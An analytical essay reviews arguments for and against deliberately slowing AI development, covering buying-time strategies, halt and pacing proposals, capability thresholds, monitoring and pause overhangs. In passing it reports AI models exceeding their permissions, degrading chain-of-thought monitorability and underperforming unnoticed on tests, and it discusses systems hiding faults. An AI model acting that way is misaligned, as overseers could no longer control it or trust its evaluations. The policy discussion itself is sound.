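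Larsen and colleagues assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 5 to 15 years, that current approaches to alignment were unlikely to work, and that existing efforts to buy time fell far short of what was needed. They also said they knew little about government. The first assumption has held up well so far. The second is harder to judge. AI agents have since repaired many well-measured failures in small models, but OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its permissions. The conclusion depends on the first two assumptions, because an extra year would help little if researchers already had forty or would have solved the problem anyway.

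### Why late delay is worth more than early delay

Buying time "at the end" means delaying AI progress shortly before companies would otherwise build dangerous systems. Suppose they would build the first ones in 2030. A law that stopped progress for all of 2027 would push that date back to 2031, and so would a failed safety test that stopped progress for a year in 2030. Either delay gives researchers an extra year and lets the field keep growing until 2031. But with the later delay, they can spend that year working with models very close to the ones they fear, rather than with 2027's models.

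Larsen and colleagues thought that most kinds of delay would give the field more people, a better understanding of the problem and more "serial time" for work in which each step depends on the one before. If the delay comes late, researchers will also know how the dangerous systems will be built, so they can test their ideas on similar ones. They may have capable AI assistants too, which the essay suggested could make a year of alignment research worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022.

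The August 2026 experiment with automated researchers makes the point about assistants less speculative, at least for failures that people can measure. But companies can use the same assistants to improve capabilities, so a late year is valuable only if development really stops or slows. Otherwise, AI progress could be at its fastest when researchers most need time.

Slowing AI now could also make it harder to slow later. Another commenter on the essay worried that careful companies might slow down now and lose the lead that would let them stop later. Grace had heard a similar argument for letting AI advance quickly, that if only a limited amount of slowing is possible, it may be better to save it. She thought the argument could go either way.

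There are still good reasons to start work before the final year. Someone has to develop the tests, draft the laws and build the equipment for checking an agreement before anyone needs them, and that can take years. People who wait also risk failing to recognise the right moment when it comes.

### Why people dismissed the idea, and Grace's replies

Grace published her essay a month after Larsen and colleagues. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, though she thought the first guess should be "probably".

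People who dismissed the idea seemed to Grace to have a double standard, because difficulty made them try harder in technical work but give up in politics. They would spend fifteen years trying to design a superhuman machine with perfect values, but would dismiss an agreement not to build the dangerous version as hopelessly ambitious. Grace suspected that if they had given up as easily on technical problems, there would be no AI safety community, because its founders would have stopped in 2005 when they noticed the obstacles.

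The objection she examined most closely was that countries and companies are in an arms race, so whoever slows down loses. She replied with some simple games. Two players each choose whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes the other's 10 units. In the more dangerous versions, building by either player may also destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table gives the average payoffs.

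| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | Building alone | Holding back while the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of disaster, each player does better by building whatever the other does, which makes it a true arms race. Building remains the best choice as long as the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player's best choice is to copy the other, so two players who trust each other will both hold back. Above 90%, neither should build.

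Grace made up these numbers to show that the situation isn't obviously an arms race, and they do show that, but it could still be one. She also reported that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. With her payoffs, that is well inside the range where both players should build. At 10%, holding back makes sense only if disaster is more than eight times as bad as losing everything to a rival. Many people would say that human extinction is much worse than that. Even then, each side should hold back only if it expects the other to do the same, so it matters a good deal whether each can check what the other is doing.

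In a more complicated model of hers, the best response to a rival that put all its effort into speed was, surprisingly, to put everything into safety, even though unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. Half the benefit of that safety work went to the rival, and making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This is an argument against racing, but it could just as well persuade someone to become a safety researcher.

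Some people told Grace that slowing AI was futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway. She answered that even a one-year delay adds eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to be useful. During the delay, relations between countries could improve, and public opinion might change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. One year of delay could also lead to more. As for the difficulty of persuading people, she found it easy to talk to strangers about AI risk, and guessed that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would slow AI a decent amount, though she admitted she had little evidence.

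She also argued that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down. Rules written by people who don't understand a technology slow things down every day, and public dislike can hold back genetic engineering even if nobody knows how it works. This is convincing if any delay will do, but it doesn't support the case for late delay well. A clumsy rule might slow safety research as much as capabilities, or exhaust public patience years before the dangerous systems are close.

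### Problems that remain after alignment

Some supporters of a pause argue that the world would need more time even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could still take most people's jobs, help a small group seize power or help a terrorist make a weapon. People would also have to decide how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, and how to keep powerful AI from locking in today's moral mistakes, including how people treat animals.

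On this view, research alone can't solve all of these problems in the decade or less that may remain. Some of them depend on questions on which philosophers have made little progress in 300 years. Most research projects address only one problem, and a serious mistake on any one problem could be catastrophic. A pause would give researchers more time to work on all of them. AI companies also have a commercial reason to work on alignment, but much less reason to work on the other problems.

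The argument for a pause is weaker if people wouldn't use the time well. Most people don't worry about the welfare of AI systems, and that might not change during a ten-year pause. A superintelligent system that really was aligned might even handle some of these questions better than people would. People could also build AI about as capable as themselves and have it work on the problems, but they would still need to pause at that point until it found answers. AI may also become good at AI research sooner than at philosophy, where it's hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so without a pause, superintelligence could arrive before anyone has the answers.

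### Those who want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical research but now campaigns for an international halt. In passages from 2022 that Grace quotes, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if the leading companies held back, others would build the dangerous system a year or two later. He argued that restraint would only delay it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

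MIRI researchers later proposed something close to that in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Because the two governments don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI applications, and development could resume once it no longer carried these risks.

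PauseAI, a campaign group that began holding protests in 2023, makes a similar demand in language meant for the public. It wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe and the public has democratic control over them. It relies on volunteers who demonstrate and write to their representatives, so people can join without having a technical background or changing jobs.

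### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown that doesn't begin with a complete halt. Larsen is the first-named author, and the co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had given feedback on the 2022 essay. They call the scenario Plan A, and it shows what they think governments should do rather than what they expect. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read that one, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

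In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI systems would have taken over all AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo explained the plan later in July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It has four principles:

- Governments prohibit "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.
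- Companies publish what they do in their research data centres, including how they train and align their models, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that no single one controls the most powerful AI.
- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's newer data centres, so that the race doesn't resume with far more computing power than before.

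In the mid-2030s, development pauses once AI systems match the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and if they don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. This is late delay on a large scale, and it relies on the AI assistants that Larsen and colleagues wrote about in 2022. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough for a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed.

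He scorns the idea that a few months could be enough. Because a misaligned system might hide its faults, developers can't rely on finding and fixing them one by one. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design. And building a safe system may inherently take longer than building an unsafe one, in which case nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

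Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. A Semafor columnist found the prospect of world leaders setting aside politics and greed a bit like a fairy tale.

The authors aren't confident either. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. He doesn't expect the world to solve these problems in time.

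Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that everything depends on joint regulation with China. Grace's game suggests the same condition, since each side should hold back only if it expects the other to. Kokotajlo argues that compliance could be checked because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He says Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would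 slow Chinese ones too.

Plan A and MIRI's proposal disagree most sharply about dangerous research, which MIRI would ban and Plan A would have companies publish. Kokotajlo expects publication to help safety researchers and expose reckless practices. Critics who prefer a halt reply that somebody could use the published ideas to build a superhuman system on modest hardware that inspectors couldn't detect. Plan A argues that most improvements in AI methods depend on large amounts of computing power, which inspectors can detect. It also warns that any agreement could eventually break down, and that a complete halt would then leave a secret project with more of an advantage. The disagreement seems to depend on how much a small group can achieve with few chips, which nobody knows.

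Other critics see no reason for either plan. The loudest objection in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so there is nothing to slow down. Someone who believes this should reject Plan A, and probably most of the 2022 essay too.

### Does warning people make things worse?

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where Larsen and colleagues published their essay. In a comment he called a quick rant, he replied that the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the essay's advice, even though he thought buying time might be the best use of his own life.

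He argued, first, that warnings can attract people to build AI. Telling people that AI could be the most powerful and dangerous technology in history seems mostly to make them want "a seat at the table" when others decide how to use it. Talented people had also joined AI companies to gain influence, but he thought they had mainly helped the companies move faster.

He also feared that political campaigning would damage the community's ability to think, because campaigners are tempted to exaggerate and their allies have reasons not to correct them. Honest people leave, and those who remain lose track of what is true. He thought young people especially shouldn't spend their first years in the field persuading others of ideas they had barely examined. When someone asked why they couldn't sacrifice a little integrity with the world at stake, Habryka answered that clear thinking would matter most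 as events became more chaotic, and that somebody would still have to solve alignment. He also thought that people who gave up a little honesty would care less about giving up more.

Finally, he expected vague concern to produce bad rules. People would fight over who controls AI and forget that it might escape everyone's control. Laws requiring AI to be transparent might make it less so if legislators didn't know what to ask for. His example was nuclear power, where he thought heavy regulation hadn't made plants safer. Grace had used the same example to show that societies can hold back a valuable technology. Both claims can be true, because badly designed rules can buy time without making anything safer. Whether that counts as success depends on what researchers do with the time.

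In *Ways to buy time*, Larsen and colleagues agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and said people should understand them deeply before starting. They thought the work could succeed only if the people doing it notice when they are speeding AI up and when campaigning is making them think less clearly. Another commenter objected that Habryka's criticism didn't apply to most of the proposals, since only the outreach involved persuading people. Someone else defended safety culture, meaning habits like looking for unexpected failures and reporting them quickly, which help whether or not anyone slows down.

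These answers work better for small projects than for the large shift the essay recommended. If only careful people with good judgement should buy time, it's hard to see how half of all alignment researchers could do it. One commenter argued that anyone the essay persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the more ambitious kinds of this work. Habryka wanted more people to buy time, but the thought of 10,000 people trying it terrified him.

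A researcher at an AI company made the same point in a reply to *Ways to buy time*, using a small experiment. The researcher had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument without a clear flaw. The researcher predicted that large-scale outreach would spread false beliefs. In January 2024, a reader wrote that this had happened, and that many educated people online had concluded that talk of extinction was hype from technology companies that wanted favourable regulation.

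Some striking examples support the claim that warnings about AI attract people to build it. Elon Musk, who worried about AI early on, helped found OpenAI and later founded xAI. *AI 2040* offers a similar explanation for the leaders of the main AI companies, guessing that they understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. Others responded to the same warnings differently. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, has funded a great deal of safety research. A few famous cases can't show which response is more common.

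The objection was probably stronger in 2022, when a warning could be the first thing an ambitious person heard about general AI. In 2026 such people can see what AI does and how much money it makes, so they are unlikely to learn from one more warning that the technology is powerful. The objection may still apply to governments. If a campaigner tells a defence minister that superintelligence would decide the next war, the minister could push for a treaty or for a crash programme to build it first.

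Larsen's views seem to have changed since the essay. In 2022 he and his co-authors hoped that worried companies would slow down together, and estimated that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others had a lead of more than six months over less careful developers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, he and his colleagues say they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk. They now look to governments, as one commenter urged in 2022. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) also asks for other people's proposals in the same detail, so that anyone can compare them. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, worked on Plan A for months.

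The shift that Larsen and colleagues wanted has not clearly happened, and neither has the influx of inexperienced campaigners that Habryka feared. If the rough count of 110 to 125 advocates is about right, they make up around a tenth of the AI safety field. Evaluators and some company safety staff also buy time, so the share of the field working to buy time is higher, but few of them are inexperienced campaigners. Habryka's objections therefore apply more to a mass movement than to a person with good judgement who joins an experienced team. However, the plans of MIRI, PauseAI and the AI Futures Project may need a mass movement to succeed.

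## The case for slowing only when safety falls behind

Someone can accept the case for late delay without wanting a complete halt. On this view, companies should keep developing AI but hold a model back whenever the safeguards it needs don't exist yet.

People who hold this view see safety research and slowing AI as complements. Researchers develop the tests needed to tell when to stop and the safeguards needed to resume safely. The delay gives them time to do this work and gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

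### How a threshold holds a model back

Under this approach, someone first defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to use without extra protection. Testers then check whether a new model has that ability. If it does, the developer must put a specified safeguard in place and delay training or release until it works. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version in which developers would coordinate a pause each time a model failed such a test.

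Anthropic wrote its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model might explain how to make a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search would provide. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. At level 3, Anthropic had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone it.

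Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives an example from February 2025. Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned that people might use it to make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they decided that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

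In that case the company did every job itself. The table compares this arrangement with the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026.

| Step | Under a company's own policy | Under Amodei's proposed law | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The company | A qualified government agency | Risk researchers, regulators |
| Test the model | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | Government or licensed private testers | Evaluators |
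| Build the safeguard | The company | The company | Security engineers, alignment and monitoring researchers |
| Check the company's work | The company, plus any outsiders it lets in | Auditors and evaluators based inside the company | Auditors, evaluators |
| Approve or block | The company's managers | A regulator | Regulators, lawyers |

Pacing also changes what existing staff do. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment during its current delay, and is moving over 100 more. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at the company, so this is a large shift even if that count was too low.

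Whether research and slowing really are complements depends on the kind of research. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability six months before the safeguard is ready, and the chance that the threshold holds it back is g. The expected time that the model spends in use without the safeguard is

(1 − g) × 6 months

If g is 50%, that is three months. If researchers finish the safeguard two months sooner, it falls to two months. If regulators instead raise g to 75%, it falls to one and a half. If both groups succeed, it falls to one month, which saves two months rather than the two and a half that their separate savings add up to. So safeguard work and enforcement work partly substitute for each other. Work on tests is different, because without a test the regulators have nothing to enforce and g is close to zero.

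The example uses invented numbers and a fixed g. In practice, a company or government will probably lose patience with an open-ended delay, so faster progress on safeguards might also make either one more likely to keep to the threshold.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Inc. Russia, 1,178 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They urged the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic backed them.

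The letter's signers wanted the world to gain the ability to slow down later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi stresses this distinction in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which collects many of their comments. Dean Ball, who works on strategic foresight at OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed too, although he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. He would use the extra time to improve interpretability, give outside auditors practice, and automate alignment research. It seems people with very different estimates of the danger could sign because the letter committed them only to preparing.

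Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, went further and argued that nobody should currently be doing capabilities research at a frontier company. He said the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He added that this holds only if the danger is great enough. thezvi didn't think the danger was great enough yet, but was much less confident of that than two weeks earlier.

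### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei had moved towards binding rules before the letter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had earlier favoured laws requiring only transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have missed them. He now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate frontier models like aeroplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those risks, and the government could block its release.

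His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", had three parts. Companies would accept evaluators on their premises, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of AI together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The sequel of 30 November turned this into five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out, and they would apply only to frontier companies:

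- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
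- For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model may not help build its successors, except through safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle is the simplest form of threshold-based pacing. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, but he proposed no thresholds and would let the agency set them.

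In a passage quoted by WPXI, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons depends on who else stops. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. In that case, the worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear, and Amodei's position would depend on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Whether companies can build AI safely seems to be the main disagreement between Amodei and those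 who want a halt, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The wait before a model helps build its successor

The fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI already helps engineers at the leading companies, but Amodei is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that this is worrying because any weakness in how people secure, monitor or train a system matters much more if that system can build its own successor.

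A waiting period limits how many times a year this can happen. The table shows the maximum number of successive model generations in a year, assuming each generation depends on the previous one and nobody makes progress during the wait.

| Wait | If a successor takes 30 days to build | If it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 365 |
| 14 days | 8 | 24 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

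The wait matters most when AI progress is fastest, so it acts as a speed limit without slowing today's development much. The one-day figure has some basis. Samuel Hammond, a supporter of pacing whom thezvi quotes, found that a simple trend line through past release dates predicts about one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that anyone would release models that often.

The plan limits the number of generations but not the size of each advance, so four in a year could still be far too many if each is a great leap. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) repeated his remarks.

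Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period, and that he thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. The voluntary wait may be so much shorter than the 90 days he wants for everyone because, without a law, a company that waited that long would fall behind rivals that didn't.

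### A common limit based on perplexity

A threshold needs a measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The logarithmic version of the measure is

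log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's published figures, which come from samples of its own code that it had kept out of training. Lower figures are better. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

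| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which GPT-6 Astra had made less reliable. He thinks AI could help find fundamental improvements in training as soon as 2027, after which capabilities might outpace monitoring.

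Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities would appear in that range.

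He also listed the measure's weaknesses. Companies test on different texts, the lowest possible value is unknown, and a given perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. The most serious weakness is that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without any change in its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. Hammond thinks recent advances in mathematics and hacking came mostly from training done after the stage that perplexity measures. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well because of this weakness.

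Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea eight days later, within hours of Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles, one of which is threshold-based pacing. Under it, a developer has to show that it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test should be whether people can monitor the model.

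The other principle goes further than any of Amodei's five. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligent system may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

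OpenAI now has a candidate for the measure but has not said who would inspect AI systems or enforce a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) observes that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what happens to a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might limit the yearly growth of frontier capabilities and that an international authority should inspect the most powerful systems.

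### Do the companies profit from limits?

All these proposals come from people whose companies sell frontier AI, and critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation but judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern.

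The timing of the November essay made people more suspicious. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. The rise is weak evidence, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scornful account of the essay, concedes that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei.

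The terms he proposed don't fit the simplest version of the charge. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Thresholds also apply first to whichever company is furthest ahead. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Altman accepts part of the criticism. He said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that wouldn't look like collusion or let the largest developers shut out competitors. He also said some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI.

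Lobbying is better evidence than motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the November essay but pointed out that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. After it leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it. Amodei now says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and he proposes testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

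### Pledges that companies can rewrite

A voluntary threshold binds a company only until the company changes it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

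The exception could cover most situations. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic decides whether a few months count as a significant lead. Companies are also most likely to cut corners when they face competition, so the old pledge would have done the most good in the cases that the new policy leaves out.

OpenAI and Meta had made similar promises. In an August 2026 letter that thezvi reprints, Senator Sanders reminded them that in 2025 each had said it would stop development if its AI reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards, and he argued that the time to stop had come. OpenAI had by then invoked its critical threshold for GPT-6 Astra, locked the model down and taken extra precautions, but Altman still intended to release it soon.

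Karnofsky gave a reasonable defence of rewriting such policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024). He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Mature standards could take decades to develop. He suggested that critics focus less on the policies' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether the companies eventually settle the open questions.

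This defence works well when a company discovers that a test was badly designed. It works less well for the pledge to pause, because the condition about rivals concerns what the company would lose by keeping its promise, not whether the model is dangerous. There is a reason for the condition, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But that means a voluntary pledge can't ensure that companies pause when they should, and Amodei more or less agrees. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He thinks safety rules for AI should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines.

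Anthropic's current measures have the same weakness. Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its next training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. But even this critic believes there was some delay, because Anthropic also disclosed one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

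### What tests may miss

A law would make the thresholds harder to change, but it would still depend on the tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in remarks reported by Common Dreams, that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in the future. If they are right, approving models one by one could let companies keep doing the same dangerous things with official approval.

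GPT-6 Astra can underperform unnoticed when told to, which gives this objection some force. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman concedes that monitoring written reasoning may become less effective. OpenAI responds by making monitorability the condition for crossing the first threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to wait if it couldn't see what its model was doing. The developer would still need a trustworthy test of monitorability.

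Testers also need time and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could therefore be released before testing was finished. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to test, government assessors could be faster than a private industry built from scratch. A job at an understaffed testing agency therefore seems more valuable than you would expect from its title.

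Evaluators inside AI companies could see things that outside testers miss. But thezvi reports that they haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports.

These problems affect Amodei's waiting period less, because it would apply to every much more capable model, whether or not anyone had found a fault in it. Regulators would only have to judge how capable the model is, which is easier than judging how dangerous it is. Perplexity might help them somewhat in judging capability.

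## The case against slowing AI deliberately

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe oppose slowing AI because they think it would make a catastrophe more likely. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave two reasons for this view in reply to Grace's essay. Computing power and methods would keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned system built afterwards could take over more easily. The burden of slowing down would also fall mostly on the developers who care about safety. Other critics are more concerned that people who might have benefited from advanced AI would die before it arrived.

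### What piles up during a pause

Shah's first worry is an overhang. If a government bans companies from training any model more capable than today's, chipmakers will still improve their chips, which have many other uses, and researchers will still find better training methods by experimenting on small models. When the ban ends, companies can use all of these improvements at once, and capabilities that would have risen over several years may jump within months.

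According to *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

Better methods would add to this. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every two years (an invented rate), each unit of computing power would achieve 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as much after a five-year pause. The same money would also buy 2^(5/2.5), or 4, times as much computing power, so it would achieve about 23 times as much in total. How much of this jump happens depends on what the rule limits.

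| What the rule limits for five years | Better chips | Better methods | Jump when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable a new model may be | Pile up | Pile up | 23 times |
| Computing power in one training run | Pile up | Companies use them as they find them | 4 times |
| Development and supply of AI chips | Don't pile up | Companies use them as they find them | None at first |
| All of these, and research on methods | Don't pile up | Don't pile up | None at first |

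A limit on chips leaves little overhang because factories take years to expand, so computing power grows gradually once the limit ends. It also slows progress less, since models keep improving through better methods. Only the last rule in the table stops progress without creating the conditions for a sudden jump later, and it is by far the hardest to enforce. Belrose complained that most proposals left out hardware because chips have so many civilian uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later plan covers both chips and research.

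The length of a pause matters as much as its design. At the rate of improvement Belrose uses, chips get only about 3% better during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. After a long pause, a government could raise the limit gradually, but Belrose notes that progress would still be faster than usual. If the government spread a ten-year backlog over five years, the computing power that a given sum could legally buy would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of the normal 1.3-fold. She also doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule while other countries were catching up. Other critics have the opposite fear, that a large overhang would frighten governments into never lifting the pause.

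Belrose cares about jumps because she thinks they create almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find its faults, correct them, and use models they have already tested to help align the next one. A jump leaves them no time to do this. She argued that this process would also be interrupted during a pause, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general systems to study and, in her view, produced mostly misleading theory.

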